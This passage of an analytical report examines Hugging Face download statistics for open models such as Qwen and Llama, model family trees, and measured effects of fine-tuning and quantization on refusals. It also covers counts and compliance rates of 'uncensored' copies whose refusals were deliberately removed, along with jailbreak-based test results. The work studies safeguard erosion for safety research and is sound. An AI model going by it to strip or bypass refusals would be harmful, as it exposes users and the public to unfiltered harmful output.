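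To reduce noise, Lambert and Brand removed days with abnormally high counts. They set the threshold at 2.5 times the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the values. If a model had between 10,000 and 14,000 downloads on the middle half of days, the range would be 4,000, and in the usual form of the test a day would be an outlier above 14,000 + 2.5 × 4,000 = 24,000 downloads. This test catches sudden spikes but misses a pipeline that fetches the model equally often every day, because those requests are part of the normal level.

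The filter also covers only data up to July 10, 2025. For August onward, Lambert and Brand added unfiltered monthly increases to the earlier totals. About 617 million of Qwen's 942 million downloads (65 percent) came after Qwen passed Llama, so they are unfiltered, compared with about 152 million of Llama's 476 million (32 percent). Qwen's two-to-one lead therefore comes mainly from unfiltered downloads, though nothing in the report suggests that its recent count is more inflated than Llama's.

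Qwen's lead also rests on small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads, slightly more than all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese developers combined. Small models take little compute to run in automated tests, and Lambert and Brand warn that test pipelines, bots and repeated requests inflate small models' counts most, so the true lead could be smaller than two to one. It could also be larger, because Hugging Face doesn't count downloads from other sites, such as ModelScope, where people in China can get Qwen.

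### Downloads against tokens

Lambert and Brand report that all the usage data they could find, including OpenRouter's, is "strongly correlated" with downloads and has a similar distribution. Longpre and colleagues thought OpenRouter's figures were skewed toward models that customers couldn't reach through an API elsewhere. An analyst could use either downloads or OpenRouter's figures to estimate which models people meet if Lambert and Brand are right, but the choice could change the estimate if OpenRouter's figures are skewed.

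Download counts and OpenRouter token counts agree best about countries. In the cumulative downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025. On OpenRouter, the Chinese share of tokens among leading open models rose from 2.8 percent to more than 70 percent in 14 months, and Chinese models took a large lead that same summer. However, both series rose steeply, and two rising series will usually correlate even if different models caused the growth in each. Lambert and Brand do not publish a correlation coefficient or say whether they compared countries, developers or individual models.

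The two measures disagree for individual developers, most clearly for Meta. Llama models' share of the OpenRouter tokens in Lambert and Brand's data fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August. Yet Llama gained more than 150 million downloads between September 2025 and March 2026, over 20 million a month. This may be partly because OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand figures for only the ten most used open models each month, so zero means that no Llama model made the top ten. Even so, a "similar distribution" is hard to reconcile with Meta ranking second by downloads and having no model in the top ten by tokens.

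Xiaomi, by contrast, gained usage without a comparable rise in downloads. It released MiMo-V2-Flash, a very large model, in December 2025, and by January the model had 27.2 percent of these tokens. DeepSeek had the largest share of any developer that month, 31.1 percent, but only 128.2 million downloads to date, a small fraction of Qwen's total. Few people have hardware that can run models this large, so most rent access from a host, which needs to download the weights only once.

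The skew that Longpre and colleagues describe doesn't fully explain these gaps, because DeepSeek also sells access through its own API. The kind of use probably matters more. Small Llama and Qwen models suit laptops, research and automated tests, which all add to download counts, while large DeepSeek and Xiaomi models suit hosted coding and agent work, which adds to token counts. Llama would therefore count heavily in an average refusal rate weighted by downloads, but not at all in one weighted by OpenRouter's top ten.

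In the first version of their paper, Longpre and colleagues called downloads the "most reliable metric". The later version more accurately describes them as a proxy for relative attention and reuse that does not directly measure deployments, API calls or revenue. Hugging Face gives similar advice in *Hugging Face Data for Research*, warning that the counts are affected by caching and other infrastructure and are less reliable for fine-grained rankings and absolute comparisons.

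### Old models that people still download

Hugging Face's August 2026 review of its own platform, *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026*, found 2.96 million public model repositories, of which 1.5 percent received 99.2 percent of all downloads. According to The AI Wire, no model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded that year, and 13 of the 25 dated from 2022. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* reports that only one model was in the top 25 by both downloads and likes, which users give to models they want to praise or remember. Software keeps downloading old, small models even though people like new, powerful ones.

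Models with fewer than a billion parameters received 83 percent of all-time downloads among Hugging Face repositories that give a size, and Hugging Face wrote when announcing the review that small models "still dominate real-world usage". The 83 percent is not evidence that most people who talk to an open model talk to one that small, because many of the most popular small models are embedding models rather than chat models. One of them, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. The AI Wire also reports the review's caveat that activity on the site does not measure API use or private deployments.

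Hugging Face's spring review attributed 49.6 percent of downloads to the 200 most downloaded models. The paper by Longpre and colleagues attributes the same percentage to 2,875 models, which are all those that had been in the top 200 in at least one week. The review's four authors also worked on the paper, so they probably shortened the paper's description and changed its meaning.

Chat models, which can refuse requests, also keep drawing downloads long after release. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came out in September 2024 and had 133.8 million downloads by May 23, 2026, in Lambert and Brand's data, an average of about 6.7 million a month. A June 2026 Hugging Face listing shows 8.79 million, which must be the 30-day figure. Programs were therefore requesting the model more often nearly two years after its release than they had on average over its life, even though Alibaba had since released Qwen3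 and Qwen3.5.

Downloads of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct have declined slowly. Meta released the model in April 2024 and followed it with version 3.1 that July, but the June 2026 listing still shows 1.03 million downloads, compared with an average of about 1.7 million a month since release.

These models are exceptions, because most open models fade quickly. Hugging Face's spring review cites research by Choksi and colleagues, who found that engagement with an open model usually peaks almost at once and lasts about six weeks on average. The few models that programmers build into other software can stay in demand for years. They matter more for safety behavior because they receive so many of the downloads.

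OpenAI can remove an old model from ChatGPT, but Meta can't withdraw the copies of Llama 3 that people already have or update their refusal training. A refusal test on Alibaba's newest model would be a poor guide to what users of Qwen2.5 encounter. The download figures suggest that Qwen2.5 may still have many users, but they don't prove it, because an old model can also stay popular through use in test pipelines, as OPT-125M has.

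The one-year limit on model age that Longpre and colleagues use would be a mistake here, because it would remove all of those 8.79 million downloads, along with those of every other chat model from 2024. The limit makes sense for studying which developers are gaining influence. To learn which safeguards people meet, it would be better to keep old models, count each user once a day, and include only models that generate text, as Lambert and Brand do. That last step would also remove embedding models, which cause much of the distortion that the age limit corrects.

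Download counts distinguish between model versions that have separate repositories, such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. But developers can change the files in a repository without changing its name. The June listing shows that Meta last updated the Llama 3 repository in June 2025, 14 months after it released the model, though the update may have been trivial. Hugging Face's download exports don't record which revision a user fetched, so even a publisher couldn't use them to tell how many copies predate a change.

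### Do guard-model downloads show that filters are running?

Anyone who runs an open-weight model has to add any filter separately. Several developers publish guard models for this purpose, such as Llama Guard, which Meta offers alongside its chat models. The ratio of a guard model's downloads to those of its companion chat model is not a reliable estimate of the share of deployments that have a filter.

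Llama-3-8B-Instruct has 1.03 million monthly downloads. If a guard model had 103,000 in the same month, a figure invented for this example, the ratio would be 10 percent, but the share of deployments that are filtered could still be almost anything. The small cases below, also invented, show how much the ratio and the share can differ.

| Case | Chat-model downloads | Guard-model downloads | Ratio | Chat deployments with a filter |
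|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company runs ten chat models behind a single guard model | 10 | 1 | 10% | 100% |
| Ten companies use no filter, while a researcher's script fetches a guard model daily for 30 days | 10 | 30 | 300% | 0% |
| Ten companies rent a filter from a cloud provider | 10 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

The researcher in the table has an ordinary reason for the downloads, since safety researchers use guard models to grade other models' answers, which requires no deployed filter. Errors can also cancel out, so a plausible ratio such as 30 percent could come from a mixture of all these cases. Even the correct share of deployments would give a hobbyist's laptop the same weight as a chatbot with a million users.

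Meta could produce a better estimate from its own request logs. Longpre and colleagues note that many Llama models are gated, meaning that users need an account and must accept conditions before downloading the files. The logs contain a scrambled identifier for each account, so Meta could calculate what fraction of the accounts that downloaded a Llama chat model also downloaded Llama Guard.

That fraction would remove repeat downloads and unrelated researchers from the estimate. It would still miss companies that use another developer's guard model or get Llama from an intermediary's repository. A company could also download Llama Guard, try it, and decide not to use it because it blocks too many customers. Someone would have to send test requests to the finished product to find out whether the filter is running.

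### Bots, missing downloads and revised totals

Under Hugging Face's published rules, anyone could inflate a model's public download count with a short script that repeatedly requests config.json, even if the model had no users. A request for the file's details would be enough. Counts can also rise by accident. In an older forum thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, jodiak described a private model that showed about 11 downloads although its owner had only viewed its page. A Hugging Face employee confirmed that the company's demonstration tool was loading the model and adding to the count, and offered to look into excluding such requests.

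Coding agents, a newer source of automated traffic, can search Hugging Face and fetch models without a person choosing each one. The AI Wire reports that Anthropic's Claude Code made up 67.8 percent of the agent traffic in April 2026, 6.4 percent in May and 44.4 percent in July. Swings this large suggest that a few heavy users or a change in one product can substantially alter the traffic. The published figures don't include the share of all downloads that comes from agents, so an analyst can't subtract agent downloads from the total.

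Spam can also get through researchers' filters. Lambert and Brand counted models built from other models only if they had more than five lifetime downloads, but a wave of spam in June 2024 exceeded that threshold and distorted their figures for the month.

Other errors make the count too low. In the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, the owner of two models reported that they had shown no downloads since their release in July, although their repositories had the right config.json files. After the owner wrote to Hugging Face, the cause turned out to be a descriptive tag, "colpali", and the count worked once the owner removed it. In another thread, *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a developer found that Hugging Face did not count real downloads but did count requests for a dummy configuration file unrelated to the model.

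Even the all-time total can fall. In June 2026 a programmer who recorded the totals every day noticed that three popular models had lost downloads over five days:

| Model | All-time downloads, June 8 | All-time downloads, June 13 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 19,704,972 | 18,001,904 | −8.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 11,183,510 | 10,782,371 | −3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6,692,783 | 5,999,035 | −10.4% |

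A Hugging Face employee replied that this was a known issue the company was working on, but did not explain the cause. The lower totals would be more accurate if Hugging Face had removed bot traffic, but the higher ones might be if the drop came from a fault in the counting software. A revision of past counts would look like a fall in current demand to anyone who calculates monthly downloads by subtracting one total from the next, as Lambert and Brand do for recent months. One forum member suggested recording such drops separately as revisions and leaving the daily estimate blank.

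The download history also leaves out deleted models, because Longpre and colleagues could include only models that were still public when they collected their data. If Hugging Face or a model's owner had removed a repository before then, whether for spam, malware or harmful content, its downloads are missing from their figures, although people who downloaded it may still have copies.

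## The Qwen family tree and inherited safeguards

A Hugging Face download count covers a single repository, but programmers often retrain, compress and republish each other's models under new names. They start from Alibaba's Qwen models more often than from any other family. If these derivatives kept Qwen's refusals, Alibaba's safety training would reach many more people than Qwen's own download counts suggest. Estimating that reach depends on how reliably Hugging Face's records link each model to its parent, and on what happens to refusals when someone changes the weights.

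### How Hugging Face builds a model tree

A model tree shows which models descend from which. Hugging Face builds it from one field, base_model, in the model card, a description file that uploaders can include with a model. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a guide for uploaders, explains that they enter the parent's name in this field. The site then infers one of four relationships, unless the uploader sets it by hand:

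- A fine-tune is a copy of the parent that someone has trained further.
- An adapter is a small set of additional weights that a program loads together with the parent.
- A merge combines the weights of two or more models, so its card can list several parents.
- A quantized copy stores the parent's weights at lower precision.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these tags to map 1.86 million models. One of its trees starts from Granite 3.1, an IBM language model, and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Granite has 18 direct children, of which 5 are fine-tunes and 13 are quantized copies. The other 128 derivatives all descend from two of the fine-tunes. If either of those two had weakened Granite's refusals, the change could have passed to dozens of later models whose makers did nothing to alter the refusals themselves.

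The tree omits models without a base-model tag. Librarian Bots' *Base model explorer*, a tool on Hugging Face, shows a base model for 37.95 percent of about 887,000 models. The tool is undated, but its data appears to date from the second half of 2024, given the total number of models. Some of the rest were trained from scratch and have no parent to name. But *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) estimated that about 60 percent of roughly 800,000 models had either no card or a card without useful information about the model's origins. Of the informative cards, fewer than half seemed to name the direct parent. Many named only the original model at the root of the tree, which hides any fine-tune in between.

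Some gaps are oversights. A Hugging Face employee, julien-c, in *[metadata] Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, asked lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models, to add a missing tag. The uploader agreed and promised to include it from then on.

A tag can also be false, since the uploader types it in and it doesn't come from comparing weights. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* proposes working out a model's descent from its weights, which could expose a false tag. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes filling in missing metadata from the model structure recorded in config.json. A fine-tune usually has the same structure as its parent, so this method may identify the family more easily than the exact parent.

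Neither method can find unpublished derivatives. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* gives the example of Composer, a commercial model that the coding tool Cursor fine-tuned from a large Chinese open model. Composer may have had more users than most derivatives in any public tree.

### Qwen's share of new derivatives

Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. Meta's Llama peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 percent. Chinese models together had 70 percent in February 2026, almost all of it from Qwen. DeepSeek gets heavy traffic on OpenRouter but is rarely used as a base for other models.

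Lambert and Brand counted a derivative only if its tag named a model they track and it had more than five downloads. Interconnects describes the download minimum as a way to select meaningful fine-tunes, but automated requests alone can meet it. Every derivative that qualifies counts equally, so 50 versions of a student's Qwen-based homework project with six downloads each would add 50 to Qwen's total, while a derivative with a million users would add one.

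They also left out copies repackaged for local use in the GGUF and MLX formats. That makes sense for a study of what developers choose to build on, because one popular model can have many such copies. But for a study of refusals, leaving them out removes some of the most relevant derivatives, the ones people run on their own laptops.

Lambert and Brand say Qwen became the primary base model "as early as June 2024", but spam distorted that month's figures, and Llama's share peaked only two months later. A safer date is May 2025, when Qwen's share began a long run at 40 percent or more. The 69 percent figure also comes from a single month, when Alibaba released Qwen3.5, and new releases tend to attract a burst of derivatives.

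### Who gets credit for a download?

DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by training a Qwen model on answers from R1, another DeepSeek model. By May 2026 it had 24.7 million downloads in Lambert and Brand's data, more than the 22.2 million of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's chat model of the same size. An analyst could credit the distilled model's downloads to DeepSeek, which did the last round of training, or to Alibaba, which made the original model.

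Longpre and colleagues call the second approach Recursive Model Attribution. It suits questions about economic influence, but it can be misleading about how far a base model's safeguards extend. The small tree below uses invented numbers to show why. The last column assumes that each downloaded copy receives one harmful request.

| Model | Parent | Downloads | Refusal rate | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
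| Base chat model | None | 300 | 90% | 270 |
| Quantized copy | Base chat model | 400 | 90% | 360 |
| Customer-service fine-tune | Base chat model | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Quantized copy of the fine-tune | Customer-service fine-tune | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Whole tree | | 1,000 | 77% | 770 |

Of the tree's 1,000 copies, 700 refuse as often as the base model does. Neither method of attributing downloads gives that number, because it depends on refusal rates and not on the shape of the tree. If each download counts for the model that someone fetched, the base has 30 percent of the downloads, and its safeguards seem to reach fewer than a third of the copies. If every download counts for the base, its share is 100 percent, and an analyst who applied its refusal rate to the whole tree would expect 900 refusals instead of 770.

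A missing tag would add another error. If the first quantized copy had no tag, the base's total would include only 600 downloads and omit 400 downloads of copies that behave just like it. Merges cause double counting, because a merge with two parents and 100 downloads can add 100 to each parent's total.

The choice of attribution method matters a great deal because of repackagers. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, lmstudio-community had 16.4 percent of downloads under its own name, more than DeepSeek (9.6 percent) and Qwen (4.6 percent) combined. Recursive attribution would credit those downloads to the developers of the original models. Two of the ten most downloaded models in this group were 4-bit copies of small chat models, one of them from Qwen2.5.

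Longpre and colleagues also report that 7 percent of downloads went to models with two or more rounds of derivation, based on the heavily downloaded models that their annotators traced by hand. It isn't entirely clear what this figure means, because the same chart lists second-round methods at 7, 5 and 4 percent of downloads, which add up to 16. Some models may have used several methods at once, or the 7 percent may refer to something narrower. Either way, the figure covers image and embedding models as well as chat models, so it doesn't measure the share of chat users whose model is two steps away from the original refusal training.

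### What fine-tuning does to refusals

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, they trained Meta's Llama 2 chat model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on common, harmless instruction datasets, and both models then complied with more harmful requests. Those models are several generations old, and the effect may be larger or smaller today. But the finding is a good reason not to assume that a version of Qwen fine-tuned for customer service or homework help still refuses everything the original does.

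*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports how often five models refused harmful medical requests. At 16-bit precision, the rates ranged from 10.2 to 74.9 percent. Two medical models had low rates, Meditron-7B at 10.2 percent and BioMistral-7B at 30.9 percent. The paper classes both as pretrained models without instruction tuning, the training stage in which a model learns to follow requests and usually to decline some of them. Medical training may therefore not have removed any refusals, since the models may have refused few requests to begin with.

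The same uncertainty applies to Qwen, because Alibaba often publishes a pretrained model and a chat version of it separately. Lambert and Brand list 21.1 million downloads for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 42.9 million for its chat version, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Developers can build on either one. A derivative of the pretrained model also belongs to the Qwen family, but it doesn't start with the chat version's refusals.

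### R1 1776

Many people who deliberately change a model's refusals want to remove nearly all of them, but some make much narrower changes. DeepSeek's R1 avoided questions about topics the Chinese government censors, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, or answered them with the government's position. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 trained to answer these questions factually. Many users would call that an improvement, because the original refusals kept people from learning history and didn't protect anyone from harm.

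A model tree lists R1 1776 as one more fine-tune of R1. Comparing the two models by overall refusal rate could be misleading. Suppose a test has 50 questions about censored history and 50 requests for help with weapons, and the original model refuses 40 of the first and 45 of the second, or 85 percent overall. A derivative that answers all the history questions and still refuses 45 weapons requests would score 45 percent. It would look much less safe, although its behavior on weapons had not changed. A fair comparison has to report the two subjects separately. It also has to include the weapons requests, because training on one subject can affect refusals on another.

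### What quantization does to refusals

Quantization compresses a model without further training, and people who download a quantized copy probably expect it to behave like the original. In the sample that Longpre and colleagues annotated, quantized models received 12.2 percent of downloads in 2025, up from 3.8 percent in 2024.

Three papers from 2026 measured what happens to refusals when models are compressed. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave three small chat models 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests so that a model won't refuse them. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and format across six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. *QuantiBias* (2026) examined a larger Qwen model at many levels of compression.

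| Model | Format | Requests | Result after quantization | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4-bit, default of the mlx-lm software | Jailbreaks | Complied about 10 points less often | Kaya |
| Qwen3-4B | 4-bit, default of the mlx-lm software | Jailbreaks | No significant change | Kaya |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4-bit AWQ | Direct | Refused 23 points less often | Kadadekar |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4-bit GPTQ | Direct | Refused 68 points less often | Kadadekar |
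| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K, roughly 2-bit | Direct | Refused 12 points less often | Kadadekar |
| Qwen3.6-27B | All levels tested | Direct | Still refused 98 percent | *QuantiBias* |

Quantization made Llama-3.2-3B more cautious in Kaya's tests and less cautious in Kadadekar's. Kaya's 4-bit copy complied with 34.8 percent of jailbreaks, compared with 45.0 percent for the original. It also refused more harmless requests that were written like jailbreaks, so it had become more cautious overall rather than better at recognizing harm. The two studies used different requests and quantization methods, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

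The effect of rounding a model's weights depends on exactly how the method rounds them, and the number of bits alone doesn't predict it. Kaya added random errors to the weights, as large as those from 4-bit rounding, and on average they barely changed how often the models complied. Q4_K_M, a popular format for local use, produced no significant shift in the two models Kaya tried and moved refusals by at most 2.7 points in Kadadekar's six. Kadadekar's full set of safety checks still rejected one of those six copies.

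Ordinary quality checks would miss many of the failures. In ten of Kadadekar's combinations, refusals fell by 11 to 68 points while answer quality held roughly steady or improved. Seven of the ten used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods. Kadadekar used a language model to judge the replies, but a second, stronger model rechecked a large sample and overturned none of the ten results.

The Qwen3.6-27B result is more reassuring for Qwen users, since the model kept refusing directly harmful requests even when compressed to about 1.1 bits per weight. Its size may have helped. But *QuantiBias* also found that compression increased bias in the model's open-ended writing, which a test of refusals would not detect. A model that refuses direct requests may also still comply when jailbroken.

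A few changed answers are not evidence of a real shift. In another of Kaya's tests, 8-bit copies got a different verdict than the original did on 3 to 10 percent of prompts, though their overall rates barely changed. A user who sees one new refusal in five requests to a compressed Qwen model has learned very little about the model.

### What uploaders disclose about risk

Uploaders could remove some of this uncertainty by testing their derivatives and reporting the results in the model card. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* asks people who upload quantized copies to link the original and document any differences in performance, but few uploaders write about risk.

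*Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) studied Hugging Face as of June 2024. Of 456,545 ready-to-use models, 15.9 percent had an evaluation on their model card and 2.2 percent had a section on risks, limitations or biases. These figures exclude placeholder text such as "More information needed", which some software inserts automatically.

They then analyzed a smaller set of models with openly available training data. The abstract gives its size as 7,902, but the text and tables give 7,092, apparently because two digits were swapped. Of these models, 7.86 percent had risk documentation, and the odds of having it were about 2.5 times as high for models that also had a reported evaluation. Among 789 models on a popular leaderboard, though, higher scores were associated with less disclosure. Users of the models that attract the most attention for their scores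 may therefore get the least warning.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) gives newer figures for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. An automated tool found a safety-risk assessment for 9.76 percent of them and technical limitations for 16.74 percent. For text-generation models alone, the paper's figures work out to 9.4 percent with a risk assessment. This doesn't prove that disclosure has improved since 2024, because the two studies selected models differently and used different tools. The newer tool found no statement of intended use on any of the cards, which is hard to believe and suggests that it misses some of what uploaders write. It can also overstate disclosure, because it checks whether a section exists, not whether the content is any good.

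Documentation also gets thinner further down the tree. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30 percent of derivatives had cards whose wording suggests they were generated automatically. Rules about use can disappear as well. In about 15 percent of 320,065 parent–child pairs, the two models had different licenses. Google's Gemma license forbids some uses, including sexually explicit chatbots, but Gemma derivatives with a different license most often had one of two that contain no such rule. The original terms may still bind the person who made the derivative, but someone who reads only the new card wouldn't know about them.

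### Choosing which derivatives to test

A tree shows only that a model may descend from Qwen, so an analyst has to test the model to find out what it refuses. Analysts can't test every derivative, but a tree can help them choose. The most downloaded derivatives are an obvious first choice, including the repackaged copies that Lambert and Brand leave out. Fine-tunes with many descendants, like the two in the Granite tree, are also worth testing early because a problem in one of them could affect a whole branch.

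Kaya's study offers a workable design, in which an analyst would send the same prompts to each derivative and its direct parent, then compare the difference in their responses with the difference between the parent and its 8-bit copy. The prompts should include harmless requests, so that the analyst doesn't mistake a model that refuses more requests of every kind for a safer one. They should also include politically sensitive questions as a separate group. Weighting the results by downloads would give a rough refusal rate for the public copies of Qwen, but it would leave out private derivatives like Composer and any system prompts and filters that people add when they run the models.

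## Copies of open models with refusals removed

Anyone with an open model's weights can alter them so that the model rarely refuses. Programmers call the result an uncensored model, and in a family tree of models it looks like any other derivative. These models matter a lot for a study of missing safeguards because their makers deliberately removed the trained refusals, and people who run them at home usually have no filter either.

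Researchers have counted uncensored models on Hugging Face at least three times and found 8,608, 11,598 and 12,360. The totals are fairly close, but the counts covered different groups of models.

### Three counts with different definitions

The security firm 10a Labs published the most recent count in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). It searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything from 15 prolific uploaders. This produced 17,727 candidates. The language model GPT-5 classified them and rejected 30.3 percent as false hits. The remaining 12,360 were 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets. The firm did not check GPT-5's decisions against human judgments, so the error rate is unknown.

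*Learning From the Best* (2026) found 2.67 million public model repositories on the site at the end of February 2026, so the 12,360 copies are about 0.5 percent of the total.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, used a broader definition that covers any model that lacks proper safeguards and can produce harmful content, whether or not someone had removed its refusals. They used software to infer each model's status from its description, parent models and training data. They then tested a sample of 84 models labeled uncensored and confirmed the label for all of them.

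*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) looked for models with refusals removed by checking for keywords in each model's name, tags or description. One keyword was "roleplay", which can also match a model that was trained to stay in character but still refuses to help with a weapon.

| | 10a Labs | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data up to | Early March 2026 | July 1, 2025 | September 9, 2025 |
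| What qualifies | Refusals removed on purpose | No proper safeguards, for any reason | A matching keyword |
| Total | 12,360 | 11,598 | 8,608 |
| Compressed copies within the total | 66% | 75% | 47.5% |
| Downloads | Not reported | 15,461 per model | 43.1 million in all |

All three totals include compressed copies. Without them, Lin and colleagues' count falls to 2,951 models and 10a Labs' count to about 4,000. Lambert and Brand exclude many compressed copies from their derivative counts, so dividing any of the three totals by theirs would overstate the uncensored share.

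Even simple searches give different counts of these models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 models with any of three tags in July 2026. *IA sans censure (abliterated)* (Guézennec, 2026) reports 8,159 in September from a search for only one of those three words. New uploads may explain some of the difference, and a tag search may also miss models that have the word only in their names.

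### What the average download count hides

The 11,598 models average 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The ten most downloaded account for 85 million of these, or 47 percent, and the rest average about 8,100 each. Only 7.9 percent of the models have more than 10,000 downloads, so the typical model has well below the overall average.

Most of the top ten models also never had refusals removed. The leader, with 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a pretrained model that the French company Mistral released without moderation. The top ten also includes two of Mistral's official chat models and four early models from the research group EleutherAI. These seven models account for about 40 percent of all the downloads. The second most liked model is Perplexity's R1 1776, which answers questions about censored Chinese history. The total of 179 million downloads is therefore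 a poor measure of demand for models with their refusals removed.

Sokhansanj's figure of 43.1 million downloads is probably closer, although the "roleplay" keyword may inflate it and download figures were missing for 837 repositories. The whole collection had only slightly more downloads than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model with 38.4 million at the time.

The top five accounts had 60.6 percent of these downloads, and the top 20 had 85.8 percent. The article's abstract attributes the 60 percent to the top 5 percent of accounts, or about 65 accounts, but the figures in the text show that it is the share of the top five accounts. 10a Labs repeats the "5 percent" claim and also applies it to the number of models instead of downloads.

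### How often uncensored models comply

In a September 2025 preprint, Sokhansanj reported that modified models complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests, compared with 18.8 percent for unmodified ones. In the journal version, published a month later, these figures were 80.0 and 19.2 percent. The test used 20 modified models, 5 unmodified ones and 50 requests.

GPT-5 graded the replies for the journal version. In a sample of 300 replies, it agreed with Sokhansanj about whether the reply complied in 99.7 percent of cases. Llama 3.3 70B agreed in only 68.3 percent, so the choice of grader could easily change a compliance rate by several points.

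Lin and colleagues found a similar gap with different prompts. The uncensored models in their sample answered 69.3 percent of harmful requests without a refusal, compared with 23.1 percent for models with safeguards. Newer uncensored models may comply more often. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found in 2026 that a version of GLM-5.3 without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

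The 74.1 and 80.0 percent figures don't measure the rate that users meet, because Sokhansanj chose models to cover the main families and sizes and didn't weight the results by downloads. The requests also differ in kind. One asks how to make an illegal drug, while another asks for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. More than a dozen test Chinese rules on subjects such as political speech and data exports. Few readers outside China would call a model less safe because it now writes the poem.

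### Repackaging and takedowns

Repackagers copy uncensored models as they do ordinary ones, and 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 copies per original. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while other producers' originals averaged fewer than two. Compression didn't bring the refusals back in tests by Lin and colleagues. The compressed copies answered 68.1 percent of harmful requests, and the uncompressed models they were made from answered 71.9 percent.

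Three accounts made 52 percent of the copies. The third account's owner claims to belong to the first account's team, so the three accounts may represent only two groups. The third account has published more than 26,000 models, only 364 of them uncensored copies, and it probably made many of those copies because it compresses almost everything. The first account takes public requests, which are better evidence that somebody wanted a particular copy.

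It is unclear how many people download the copies. Sokhansanj reports that quantized models were 47.5 percent of the repositories but had only 10.1 percent of the downloads. The 10.1 percent may be far too low, because Sokhansanj identified quantized models by their names and tags without checking the files. The largest repackager in the 10a Labs report had 21.5 percent of the downloads in Sokhansanj's data, which is hard to reconcile with the lower figure unless many of that account's copies were not labeled as quantized. If the 10.1 percent were accurate, repackaging would matter much less than 10a Labs suggests.

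The second of the three accounts and its 936 copies have disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs states that these persist as copies elsewhere, but doesn't report how many of the 936 it found. Many probably do persist, because the originals belonged to other people, other repackagers often compress the same models, and Lin and colleagues found 33 percent of their uncensored models on at least one of five other platforms. An analyst could find out how many remain by searching for each of the 936.

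Without the account, the number of copies falls from 8,164 to 7,228, and the average per original falls from 2.4 to 2.1. The account's past downloads also drop out of any later dataset that covers only models that are still public, as the one Longpre and colleagues built does. Anyone who saved a copy can still run it, so the lower counts could be mistaken for a decline in use.

Takedowns can also be selective. In October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. According to Stokel-Walker, Hugging Face left up another modified GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, which users could get only after accepting conditions, and did not answer questions about why it treated the two differently. Its policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code, but removing a model's refusals doesn't by itself prove that it was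 designed for either.

Some users have saved copies of models in case the originals are removed from Hugging Face. A post on PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean forum for AI programmers, describes a members-only file-sharing archive of 33 models, 23 of them with refusals removed. All the source repositories were still on Hugging Face on December 1. Hugging Face's download count doesn't include transfers between the archive's members.

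### Do applications follow ease of installation?

Programmers can also get uncensored models through Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own computer. A single command installs any model from its library of ready-made models. 10a Labs argues that the number of applications depends more on such convenience than on how many models people upload.

The firm searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. Of these, 43 percent mention Ollama in the README, the file that introduces a project, and 14 percent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, and growth began to accelerate in mid-2025. The monthly average for original uncensored models jumped later, in November 2025, from about 89 to 338.

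This timing rules out the November jump as the cause of the earlier growth in applications, but earlier uploads could still have contributed. Lin and colleagues counted 42 new uncensored models in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025, so monthly uploads had grown about twentyfold before applications took off. 10a Labs also doesn't measure when Ollama's library became convenient enough to affect how many applications people built. Better open models would fit the same dates, as would coding assistants that help people build a small application in an evening. Applications built on ordinary models may have grown just as fast, and without that comparison we can't tell whether the growth was specific to uncensored models.

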